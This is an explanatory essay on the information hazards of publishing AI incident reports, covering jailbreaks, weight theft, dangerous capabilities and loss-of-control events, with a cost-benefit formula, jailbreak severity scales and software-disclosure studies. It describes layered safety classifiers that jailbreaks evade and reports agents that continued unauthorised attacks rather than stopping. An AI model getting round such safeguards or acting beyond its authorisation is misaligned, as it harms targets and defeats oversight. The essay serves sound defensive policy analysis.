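# Information hazards in publishing details of AI security and capability incidents

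## Information hazards and the contents of an AI incident report

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Weapons researchers and biologists have long faced this problem, and it now arises in artificial intelligence (AI) whenever someone has to report an incident. Thieves may copy a company's model. A user may find a way to make a chatbot help with a crime, or testers may discover that a new system can do something dangerous. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself with software tools, may do things its developer never authorised. Customers, governments and competing companies have good reasons to want the details of such incidents, but people who would like to repeat them want the details too.

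An incident report is an account of an AI security or capability incident, written for the public, a regulator or other developers. How much detail it should include depends on what harm someone could do with the details and who will see them.

### How true information can do harm

The philosophy paper *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". An accurate account of how someone stole a model may therefore qualify, but a false rumour of a theft does not, even if it causes damage. The definition does not settle whether anyone should withhold such information. Bostrom catalogued these harms but expressly declined to work out how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

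His examples range from nuclear weapons and pathogens to burglars and film endings. Four of his types apply fairly directly to AI incidents.

- **Data hazard.** Specific data create the risk. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The AI counterpart is the exact text of an input that gets a chatbot to give forbidden help. Nobody needs to understand why it works in order to paste it in.
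- **Idea hazard.** A general idea creates the risk, with no detailed specification attached. Bostrom points out that showing a thing to be possible can be enough to set a capable person working on it. Suppose a company announces that its chatbot guided an untrained user through a break-in at a bank. The announcement contains no instructions, but a criminal who had assumed that chatbots were useless for this now has a reason to spend a weekend trying.
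- **Attention hazard.** The information is already public, and the harm comes from pointing at it. An attacker has countless avenues to choose from, so anything that shortens the list saves work. If researchers have published fifty ways round a model's safeguards and only one still works, a report that names the one contains nothing new and could spare an attacker forty-nine failures.
- **Template hazard.** This is the loosest of the four. Bostrom introduces it with bad role models, and with firms whose ways of working a competitor might imitate. What spreads is a pattern of conduct. A chronological account of how a criminal gang divided its work between its members and an AI agent could serve another gang as a plan of organisation, even after an editor had taken out every technical particular.

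One sentence in a report can belong to several of these types at once, and identifying a hazard does not settle how to respond to it. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. Sometimes the problem is that information is partial, and the solution is to provide more. Clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden information is worth having. Bostrom also observed that policies restricting information have historically often served special interests, which gives outsiders some reason for suspicion. An AI company deciding how much to disclose about its own failure has a great deal to gain from silence, whether or not its safety argument is sound.

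### Four kinds of incident

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. The model learns these numbers from data during training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most users of a commercial chatbot never handle the weights directly. They send a request, or prompt, to the developer's computers and get an answer back, so the developer can refuse requests, close accounts and fix faults.

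**Theft of weights** takes that position away. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on their own machines, where nobody monitors its use. Some developers deliberately publish their weights as open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks from released weights as spreading irreversibly and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Someone with a stolen copy could likewise share it and remove its safeguards.

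A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. Developers usually train the model to refuse certain requests and also add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Fast classifiers screen each exchange as it happens, slower and more thorough ones examine the exchanges that the fast ones flagged, and other monitors periodically review the accumulated logs. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests, which makes it much more valuable to an attacker, who needs to find only one.

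**A dangerous capability** is something a model can do that would help a person cause serious harm. Testers, or sometimes users, can discover one without any attack or breakdown. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives examples including deception, weapons development, and cyber or biological abilities with both good and bad uses. The danger depends on uplift, meaning what the model lets an attacker do beyond what they could already do. A model that recites a chemistry textbook gives a chemist very little uplift. An inconclusive test result can also be a finding. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

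**A loss-of-control event** is an episode in which an AI system takes consequential actions its developer did not authorise. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two official definitions, which differ on how severe the event must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases with no clear path back to control, so a system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off would not count. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses this stricter definition because its subject is catastrophe. The broader one is more useful for incident reports, if only because people are unlikely to be able to report on an event that nobody can stop.

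*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews twenty-two real cases of the broader sort. OpenAI attributed one incident to impossible tasks in a test, the models' persistence over long tasks, and the messages they sent one another. In another case, an Anthropic research model stopped an attack after working out that the machine it had entered was unrelated to its exercise. This was unusual, as the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help in thirteen of the twenty-two accounts, and five accounts do not cover the point. People tend to write a report after an attempt has succeeded, so these counts describe written reports rather than agents in general.

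### Five levels of detail

An incident report can stop at any of five levels of detail: that the incident happened, its effects, its cause, the method, and the working material such as prompts or code. In an invented example, a user jailbreaks a chatbot run by a developer called Larkfield, gets it to write malicious software, and attacks two freight companies.

| Level | What Larkfield publishes | What defenders can do with it | What an attacker gains |
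|---|---|---|---|
| That it happened | A user jailbroke the model and used it to write malicious software. | Ask whether the incident affects them, and look out for more. | The safeguards can fail, so an attempt may be worth the trouble. |
| Effects | The software locked two freight companies out of their files for four days. | Warn similar firms and judge how serious the failure was. | The model's code was good enough to do damage. |
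| Cause | An update had disconnected the safety classifier from one version of the product, leaving only the model's own training in the way. | Check other products for the same fault, and ask why Larkfield missed it. | A sense of which safeguard normally does the work. |
| Method | How the user disguised the requests, in what order they came, and which parts of the job the user did alone. | Test whether other models give way to the same approach. | A plan, with the wording still to work out. |
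| Working material | The prompts word for word, and the code the model wrote. | Reproduce the failure exactly and confirm the repair. | Something to copy, with little skill required. |

Bostrom's types are spread unevenly across the table. The first row can already be an idea hazard. Effects and cause are mostly attention hazards, the method introduces a template hazard, and the working material is a clear data hazard. The levels therefore rank reports by how specific they are, and danger does not necessarily rise in equal steps. The first row might be more useful than the other four to an expert attacker who had never thought of the attack. A beginner could read the first three rows and still not know where to start.

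The row for the cause is awkward because the risk of publishing it depends on what the cause was. Larkfield's fault was its own mistake, and a description of it is of little use to anyone planning a crime once engineers have reconnected the classifier. The same is true of some real cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, traced some loss-of-control runs to a badly configured task that led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed. Other laboratories can check their own tests for that error, and it seems of little use to a criminal. But if Larkfield's classifier had been running normally and had a blind spot that every company's classifiers shared, naming the cause would come close to revealing the method.

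The contents of the upper levels also depend on the kind of incident. For a theft of weights, the working material would include the intruder's tools and, in the worst case, the weights themselves. For a dangerous capability, the method is how testers elicited it from the model, and the working material might be the model's harmful answers. For a loss-of-control event, the fullest report would reproduce the agent's logs.

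Official reporting forms mostly fall in the middle of the scale. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a later, final report. The OECD's framework has more detailed categories of cause from the start, such as human error or intentional misuse, and room to describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to a lack of agreement about what incident reports are for. A report that only has to flag an event for investigators can stop at the effects, but others need much more detail to analyse the causes.

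### Who reads the report

Affected parties, such as the two freight companies, need to know that the incident happened, what it did to them and how to protect themselves. They usually don't need to know the method. Other developers need to know the cause and the method, and sometimes the prompts, to find out whether their own models fail in the same way.

Regulators need enough evidence to check the developer's account. That can mean seeing very sensitive material, so Kolt and colleagues ask for government recipients who can keep it secure, understand it, act on it and stay impartial. Under their scheme, government would receive details of how a company builds its models, while competitors and independent experts would receive information about risks, harms and safeguards. A competitor would qualify only by contributing reports of its own. Researchers outside the companies need the method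 to tell whether a claimed repair works, and they also need the working material to reproduce a failure exactly.

The public mostly needs to know an incident's effects and cause, including whether anyone was hurt and whether the developer was careless. There is some evidence that disclosing this much can change behaviour. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI providers that narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Both disclosures reported results and contained nothing close to instructions.

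Attackers also read public incident reports. The less skilled they are, the more they depend on a report to supply the method and working material. Published reports can also affect AI models, because developers train them on large collections of text that may include accounts of earlier models misbehaving.

A report on an open website gives all of these readers the same detail at once. Tiered access would instead give different readers different amounts according to their need and vetting. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured something like it for the models that experts use to estimate AI risks.

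### Reporting to a regulator is not publishing

The law distinguishes between reporting an incident to regulators and disclosing it to the public, although public argument often treats disclosure as a single act. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authorities but, as *Whose Risks Count?* notes, has no such duty towards the public. The reporting deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents.

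California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, works in a similar way. A developer has fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the digest of the bill on CalMatters. The statute, in the copy that CounselStack hosts, exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act, the law through which people request government documents. It also requires officials to weigh risks to public safety, national security, trade secrets and the developer's own cybersecurity before passing reports on. A company can still publish its own account, but it can meet its duty to the state without telling the public anything.

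Even a confidential report carries some risk. Kolt and colleagues list information hazards among the obstacles to their scheme, because criminals could intercept a report or its intended recipients could misuse it. A government office that collects detailed accounts of how AI safeguards fail becomes a valuable target for attackers.

The duty to report is also narrower than the four kinds of incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California counts theft of weights or loss of control as critical if it causes death or bodily injury, and it also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Only one category covers events that have not yet done any harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The narrowness was partly deliberate, since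 a California State Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. New York has since adopted California's definition. Under that definition, developers would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thief had not yet done any harm with them, a universal jailbreak that a researcher found before any criminal did, or a dangerous capability discovered in testing. These two laws leave it to the developer, or to the outsider who made the discovery, to decide whether to tell anyone.

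## How a published detail helps an attacker, and how to estimate the harm

A published detail leads to an extra attack only if a reader with a motive finds the report, understands it, adapts it to their own purpose and reaches a target that is still vulnerable. The reader must also have had no other way of getting the method, because otherwise the attack would have happened anyway.

Take Larkfield, the invented developer whose chatbot helped a user attack two freight companies, and suppose that it publishes the user's method.

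### From report to attack

Most readers of Larkfield's report don't want to attack anyone, and few would-be attackers will ever open it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. The factors it considers include how attentive attackers are, which channel a publication uses, and how the contents are presented. A paragraph deep in a technical appendix will probably reach fewer attackers than a short video about the same trick.

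An attacker may also find the report but be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, in which people gain most from a publication because they can apply it but could not have discovered its contents themselves. The zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight mainly helps very capable people who had nearly reached it on their own. Ready-made code mainly helps less capable people, since an expert could write it from a description. By the same logic, Larkfield's account of the method would be most useful to a competent criminal, and the exact prompts to a beginner.

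Lack of skill probably protects less than it did in 2020, because an attacker can now ask an AI model to do the hard parts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small difference. The sample may not represent attackers in general, because it includes only people Anthropic caught and cases with enough detail to study. Still, if an editor leaves a step out of a report because novices could not work it out themselves, another model may be able to supply it.

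An attacker has to do further work to adapt a published method. In software security, a proof of concept shows that a flaw exists, but as Anthropic explains in a discussion of tests for AI models, it does not establish that an attacker could use the flaw to cause harm. ExploitBench, one of those tests, divides the work of building a usable attack from a flaw into 16 separate capabilities. Larkfield's user did part of the work without the chatbot, and anyone copying the attack would have to do that part too.

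The vulnerability may be fixed by the time the attacker is ready to use it. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security firm 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew about on several Anthropic models. It got 130 to work on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The counts are the firm's own, and 11 is a minimum because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before testing finished. On these figures, most of the known jailbreaks no longer worked on the newest model, but an attacker could use an older, less capable model for as long as Anthropic offered it. With an open-weight model, an attacker can keep using the vulnerable version indefinitely.

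The last question is whether the attacker had another source. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the possibility that the attacker would have discovered the method alone or learned it from other attackers. Experts can sometimes discover a method very quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A criminal group with that much talent would not need Larkfield's report. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against reasoning only from the most capable attackers, since a publication can make a large difference to less capable ones.

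### A simple estimate

These steps fit into a short formula:

added attacks = N × v × (1 − r)

N is the number of attackers who would find, understand, adapt and use the report, v is the share of targets still vulnerable, and r is the chance that these attackers would have had the method anyway. The formula assumes that each attacker makes one attempt, which succeeds whenever the target is vulnerable.

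Defenders also read the report. If reading it lets them prevent D attacks, the net effect of publishing is N × v × (1 − r) − D. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| What Larkfield does | N | v | r | Added attacks | D | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method before a fix | 200 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 36 | 20 | 16 more attacks |
| Publishes the method after a fix | 200 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 6 | 20 | 14 fewer |
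| Publishes before a fix a method that most attackers already know | 200 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 6 | 20 | 14 fewer |
| Publishes only the cause, before a fix | 50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 9 | 15 | 6 fewer |

The fix turns publication from a net harm into a net benefit. With N, r and D as in the first row, publication breaks even when one target in six is still vulnerable. The result in the third row is the same as in the second, even without a fix, because a report adds little when criminals already have the method. In the last row, Larkfield leaves out the method, so most attackers can't use the report, but it is also less useful to defenders.

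D depends partly on v. Once Larkfield has fixed its own chatbot, there are fewer attacks on it left to prevent. A D of 20 after the fix makes sense only if the report helps elsewhere, for instance because other developers' models have the same weakness or companies need to check whether someone has already broken in.

Waiting for the fix can also reduce D if attackers already have the method and the people who could stop them do not know about it. Suppose the 20 prevented attacks would have come at a rate of five a week for four weeks. If Larkfield takes three weeks to make the repair and says nothing in the meantime, only five remain to prevent, and the net effect of publishing after the fix changes from 14 fewer attacks to one more. That is still much better than the 16 extra attacks from publishing at once, but a warning could have stopped the 15 attacks that went ahead. A private warning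 could prevent most of those attacks if Larkfield knows whom to warn, but not if the defenders are thousands of businesses it has never heard of.

Because r is an average, it can hide large differences in attackers' chances of finding the method. An r of 0.40 might mean that 80 of the 200 attackers were experts certain to find it and the other 120 had no chance. All 36 added attacks would then come from the 120. If those people could only copy prompts, Larkfield could prevent all 36 attacks by removing the prompts, and still publish the method in general terms.

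A serious attempt would replace single numbers with ranges. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) does something similar for a related question, how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. It estimates the risk with little or no AI from threat data, past cases and expert review, and represents this as a network of linked probabilities. It then uses models' scores on hacking tests as evidence of how far AI would change those probabilities. For one scenario, cybersecurity experts supplied estimates with confidence intervals.

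For Larkfield, if N could be anything from 50 to 400, v from 0.10 to 0.50 and r from 0.20 to 0.80, publishing could add anywhere from 1 to 160 attacks. With D at 20, that range is too wide to show whether publishing helps or hurts. The formula is still worth writing down, because people using it have to say which number they disagree about. For example, "criminals already know this" is a claim about r, and "we've fixed it" is a claim about v.

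### What makes a report more useful to defenders

Much of Shevlane and Dafoe's paper is about what makes D large or small. It responds to a 2019 debate over OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse. Critics borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would work out what was withheld anyway, that defenders need to study the threat, and that secrecy is a poor defence. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding the original was futile.

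Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these arguments often work for software, because programmers can usually write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it easily. Attackers are also fairly likely to find software flaws on their own. Other fields lack some or all of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems. The arguments are weaker still for nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

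The paper suggests that AI research will often resemble these harder cases, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have already imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and no patch can stop people trusting familiar voices. Software that detects AI output offers some protection, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call for a fake voice might require mass surveillance. The paper tentatively concludes that publication would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

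That conclusion only partly applies to incident reports. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that creates a new ability, whereas a jailbreak report describes a fault in a product. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can change the safeguards for every user at once, which is close to the favourable software case. But the repairs are less clean than software patches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CNAS regards jailbreaks as fundamental to machine learning, so a developer can block one method and still have the underlying weakness.

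The same factors apply differently to the other kinds of incident. After a theft of model weights, a company can close the route the thief used, but it cannot get the copied weights back. Defenders may be able to do very little about a dangerous biological capability, as with the viruses without vaccines that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss. The case for openness looks stronger for loss-of-control events. In an appendix on unintended harm, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a key remedy is to fix the technology itself. Other developers therefore need reports of these events most, because they can act on them.

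Shevlane and Dafoe also make a recommendation that is harder to accept, which is that researchers should set aside two common arguments for publishing: that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and that it adds little to what is already in print. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This makes sense for a method that nobody has published yet. If five laboratories each set r close to 1 because they expect the other four to publish, all five will publish, and attackers will get a method that none of the laboratories had to release. The recommendation is much less convincing when the method has been on a public website for a year, since Larkfield would then protect almost nobody by withholding it.

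### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

A developer that has just received a jailbreak report has no time to study N and r, so it may settle for a severity score. In July 2026, after a dispute over how serious one Fable 5 jailbreak was, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with industry partners. The scale covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks and scores them on four axes.

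- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The highest score goes to one that yields expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth of capability gain is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
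- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models. Expertise in hacking belongs under capability gain.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may not lower the provisional level, but they may raise it, for example when no fix is likely soon or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

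Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show why timing matters. This flaw in a very widely used piece of software became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today scores zero for capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

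Publication affects the score through discoverability. A technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. Publishing the method can therefore raise a jailbreak's discoverability score from 0 to the maximum without any change in the model. The effect on the overall level depends on the other three scores, and a widely known technique that gives attackers nothing new stays at CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switched off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

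Publishing a jailbreak raises discoverability, but publishing a flaw the jailbroken model found can lower capability gain once toolmakers have added the flaw to their scanners, as happened after Log4Shell was published.

The score of 0 for confidentiality is too low in some cases. One reporter's silence doesn't stop someone else from finding the same technique, and the six-hour search for a GPT-5.5 jailbreak suggests that specialists may not need long. The draft partly addresses this by giving the maximum score to anything very easy to find, but a moderately easy technique known only to discreet people could still score 0. This could also discourage private reporting, because Anthropic proposes to use the scores to decide how urgently it responds. A researcher who reports privately could get a lower score, and a slower fix, than one who posts the method online. Assessors could correct for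 this by raising the level.

In June, CNAS had proposed four axes for the US government to use when assessing jailbreaks. They partly overlap with Anthropic's.

| Question | Anthropic | CNAS | Place in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker now do? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Harm per attack |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality | Attacks per attacker |
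| Does it last through a long conversation or an agent's task? | No separate axis | Depth | Harm per attack |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion | N |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | N and r |
| How many targets are still open? | A reason to raise the level | No axis | v |
| How many attacks would publication prevent? | No axis | No axis | D |

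Depth is a useful addition, because a jailbreak that keeps an AI agent working on a break-in for hours is more worrying than one that produces a single forbidden answer. CNAS's diffusion axis is more helpful to someone editing a report, because it treats an openly published technique and an openly published prompt as different degrees of spread, which matches the distinction between the method and the working material. Anthropic's draft gives a public technique the full discoverability score whether or not the prompt is also public, so the difference could affect the total only through ease of weaponization. But CNAS only names its axes and describes their range, without explaining how to score them or add them up.

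Anthropic's numbers may not last long either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of a similar framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The framework scores four components from zero to three and groups them under severity and likelihood. Capability gain again matters most, because it limits how much the other scores can change the result. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

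### What the estimate and the scores leave out

Neither scale has a term for D. A CJS-4 rating indicates that a jailbreak is dangerous, but that could be a reason to keep the method quiet or to warn every other developer immediately, and the rating isn't enough to decide between them.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft jailbreak severity scale with the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS base scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to attack. A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, therefore uses more than 1,400 features to estimate the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. The article predicts that jailbreak scores will need similar additions, because the same technique poses a different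 risk in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's live systems. It also says outsiders are unlikely to trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates.

Better data would improve the estimate of v, because a developer can test how often a published method still works. The other terms are harder to estimate. Nobody observes r directly, because attackers rarely explain where they learned a method, and even a complete record of attacks would not show which ones would have happened without the report. D cannot be observed directly either, because it counts attacks that did not take place. The estimate also treats a report as a single event, although the text stays online and may become useful to attackers again when a new model has an old weakness.

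Multiplying the number of attacks by an average loss does not capture severity well. Thirty-six nuisance attacks could do less harm than one that shuts down a hospital, and the average depends heavily on rare disasters, for which there is little historical data. The two jailbreak scales do address severity, but Anthropic's covers only cyberattacks, and neither was designed for stolen weights or for an agent that acts without authorisation.

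Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately excluded from their framework any benefits of openness beyond security, such as the ability to hold laboratories to account, but they accept that these benefits can outweigh a loss of security. If Larkfield's report leads to six more attacks and also reveals that the company had ignored its own engineers' warnings, the estimate includes only the six attacks.

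## Evidence on attacks and imitation after publication in other fields

Larkfield can publish its report or withhold it, but not both, so it will never know how many attacks its decision added or prevented. Software security offers the closest thing to a test, because researchers there have counted attacks on the same flaws before and after disclosure, and compared flaws that had a fix with flaws that did not. Publication usually seems to bring more attacks, at least for a while, but the most striking figures make the size of the increase look much more certain than it is.

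The software's maker usually repairs a flaw by releasing a patch, a correction that users install. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a machine. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before the public knows about it.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

The most dramatic figures come from *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012). The study used two sets of records from customers of the antivirus company Symantec. One listed program files downloaded onto 11 million computers, whether or not anyone suspected them at the time. The other listed detections of files Symantec had already identified as malicious. Bilge and Dumitras took malicious files that exploited known flaws and searched the download records for copies that had appeared before each flaw became public.

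Bilge and Dumitras found 18 zero-days disclosed between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. Attackers had used these flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the 18, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files rose by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. Attackers often repackage the same exploit to make it look new, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this alone could explain such an increase in files. They think it more likely that other attackers were reusing exploits that had already worked.

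This is fairly literal imitation. In the Larkfield estimate, r is the chance that an attacker would have had the method anyway. A few capable groups had it for months, but r must have been low for most of those who used it later.

The factor of 100,000 is still a poor guide to the effect of disclosure, because it combines a change in attacks with a change in how Symantec recorded them. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before the day of disclosure and antivirus detections after it. The two sets of records covered different numbers of computers over different periods, and the download records included only program files, from users who had agreed to share them.

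The sample may also leave out flaws that attackers abandoned for good at disclosure. To find a zero-day, Bilge and Dumitras needed a malicious file that Symantec's products had detected, usually after disclosure, and an abandoned flaw might have left nothing to detect. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported, partly because some attacks came through websites or hit very few victims.

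Some of the attacks around the time of a disclosure would have happened later without it. Bilge and Dumitras describe a file used in the 2011 break-in at the security company RSA. Attackers sent the file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public, apparently to use the flaw as much as they could before someone found and fixed it.

### Publication with and without a patch

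Six years earlier, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, had used the same instrument throughout, a set of 14 honeypots. These are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to identify. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and looked for attempts to exploit them during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time, a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks.

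The results depend heavily on the method of analysis. The table gives the change in attacks per computer per day, and the second row is recalculated from the paper's figures.

| Method of analysis | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a flaw that is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes from one period to the next | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| The same, with an apparent sign error corrected | About 0.25 more | Almost no change |
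| Regression with a separate baseline for each flaw | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
| Regression that also allows for time since publication and patching | More | About 31 fewer |

The apparent error is in the fourth period. Average attacks on flaws that were public without a patch fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the change appears in the paper's table as a rise of 1.96, and the table's averages include the mistake. With the sign corrected, the simplest comparison no longer shows a benefit from patching. The last row's reduction of 31 attacks a day is also hard to believe, because flaws in the sample received less than one attack a day on average, whatever their status.

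In all four rows, publication increases attacks, although even this result rests on few cases. Over the year, the number of secret flaws fell from 38 to 5, while the number of public, unpatched flaws stayed at about 80. The researchers therefore probably saw very few flaws become public and stay unpatched for long. Most of the unpatched flaws were old, and those that attackers exploited had been public for nearly two and a half years on average.

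When a flaw became public together with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for a flaw published without one. Arora and colleagues infer that a patch contains information that helps attackers build exploits sooner. This is plausible, since a patch shows which part of the program was wrong. But vendors may also be quicker to patch popular software, which attackers would want to exploit quickly anyway.

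Patches can help attackers in this way only if many users are slow to install them. The study counted attempts, so it cannot show how many would have succeeded against an up-to-date computer, or how much damage they would have done. A honeypot also attracts many crude, automated attacks and very few carefully targeted ones.

### Earlier attacks and earlier repairs

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares two ways of disclosing software flaws. Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells everyone at once. Under limited disclosure, they first tell the software's vendor or security companies, which gives those companies a head start on a fix. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to the researchers' summary in the LSE Business Review.

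Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure led to earlier attacks than limited disclosure, and that these attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. But the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same under both kinds of disclosure. They take the earlier end as a sign that defenders also acted sooner, since attackers give up on an attack once it stops working. They decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

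Their result complicates the estimate for Larkfield, which counts attacks regardless of when they happen or whom they hit. Two policies could produce the same number of attacks but distribute the harm differently. If attacks come early, a bank with its own security team may be ready within hours, while a small clinic that updates its computers once a month is not. The LSE article makes a similar point about weaker and poorer groups, and adds that disclosure may help defenders less when they are already overburdened. The comparison also has a problem, because people chose how to disclose each flaw. Someone might announce a flaw to everyone because criminals are already using it, and those attacks would have started early under either policy.

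Publication may also put pressure on the vendor. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) used records from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus, and found that disclosure speeds up patches. The Larkfield estimate leaves out this benefit if it treats the repair date as fixed. A company that would take three months to make a quiet repair might take three weeks once customers are asking about it.

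Immediate publication makes vendors patch faster because it puts their customers in more danger, so faster patches do not show that it is safer overall. A private warning with a firm deadline might create much of the same pressure with less danger.

### How quickly attackers act now

Attackers now exploit vulnerabilities sooner than they did in the older studies. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's threat researchers measured an average of 63 days between a patch and the first exploitation in 2018. By 2024 the average was minus one day. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning exploitation began on average a week before the patch was available.

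If attackers exploit a flaw before the patch and before any public notice, publication cannot have caused the exploitation. A few zero-days that attackers used for months could also make the average time from patch to exploitation negative, even if attackers began exploiting most flaws after the patch came out.

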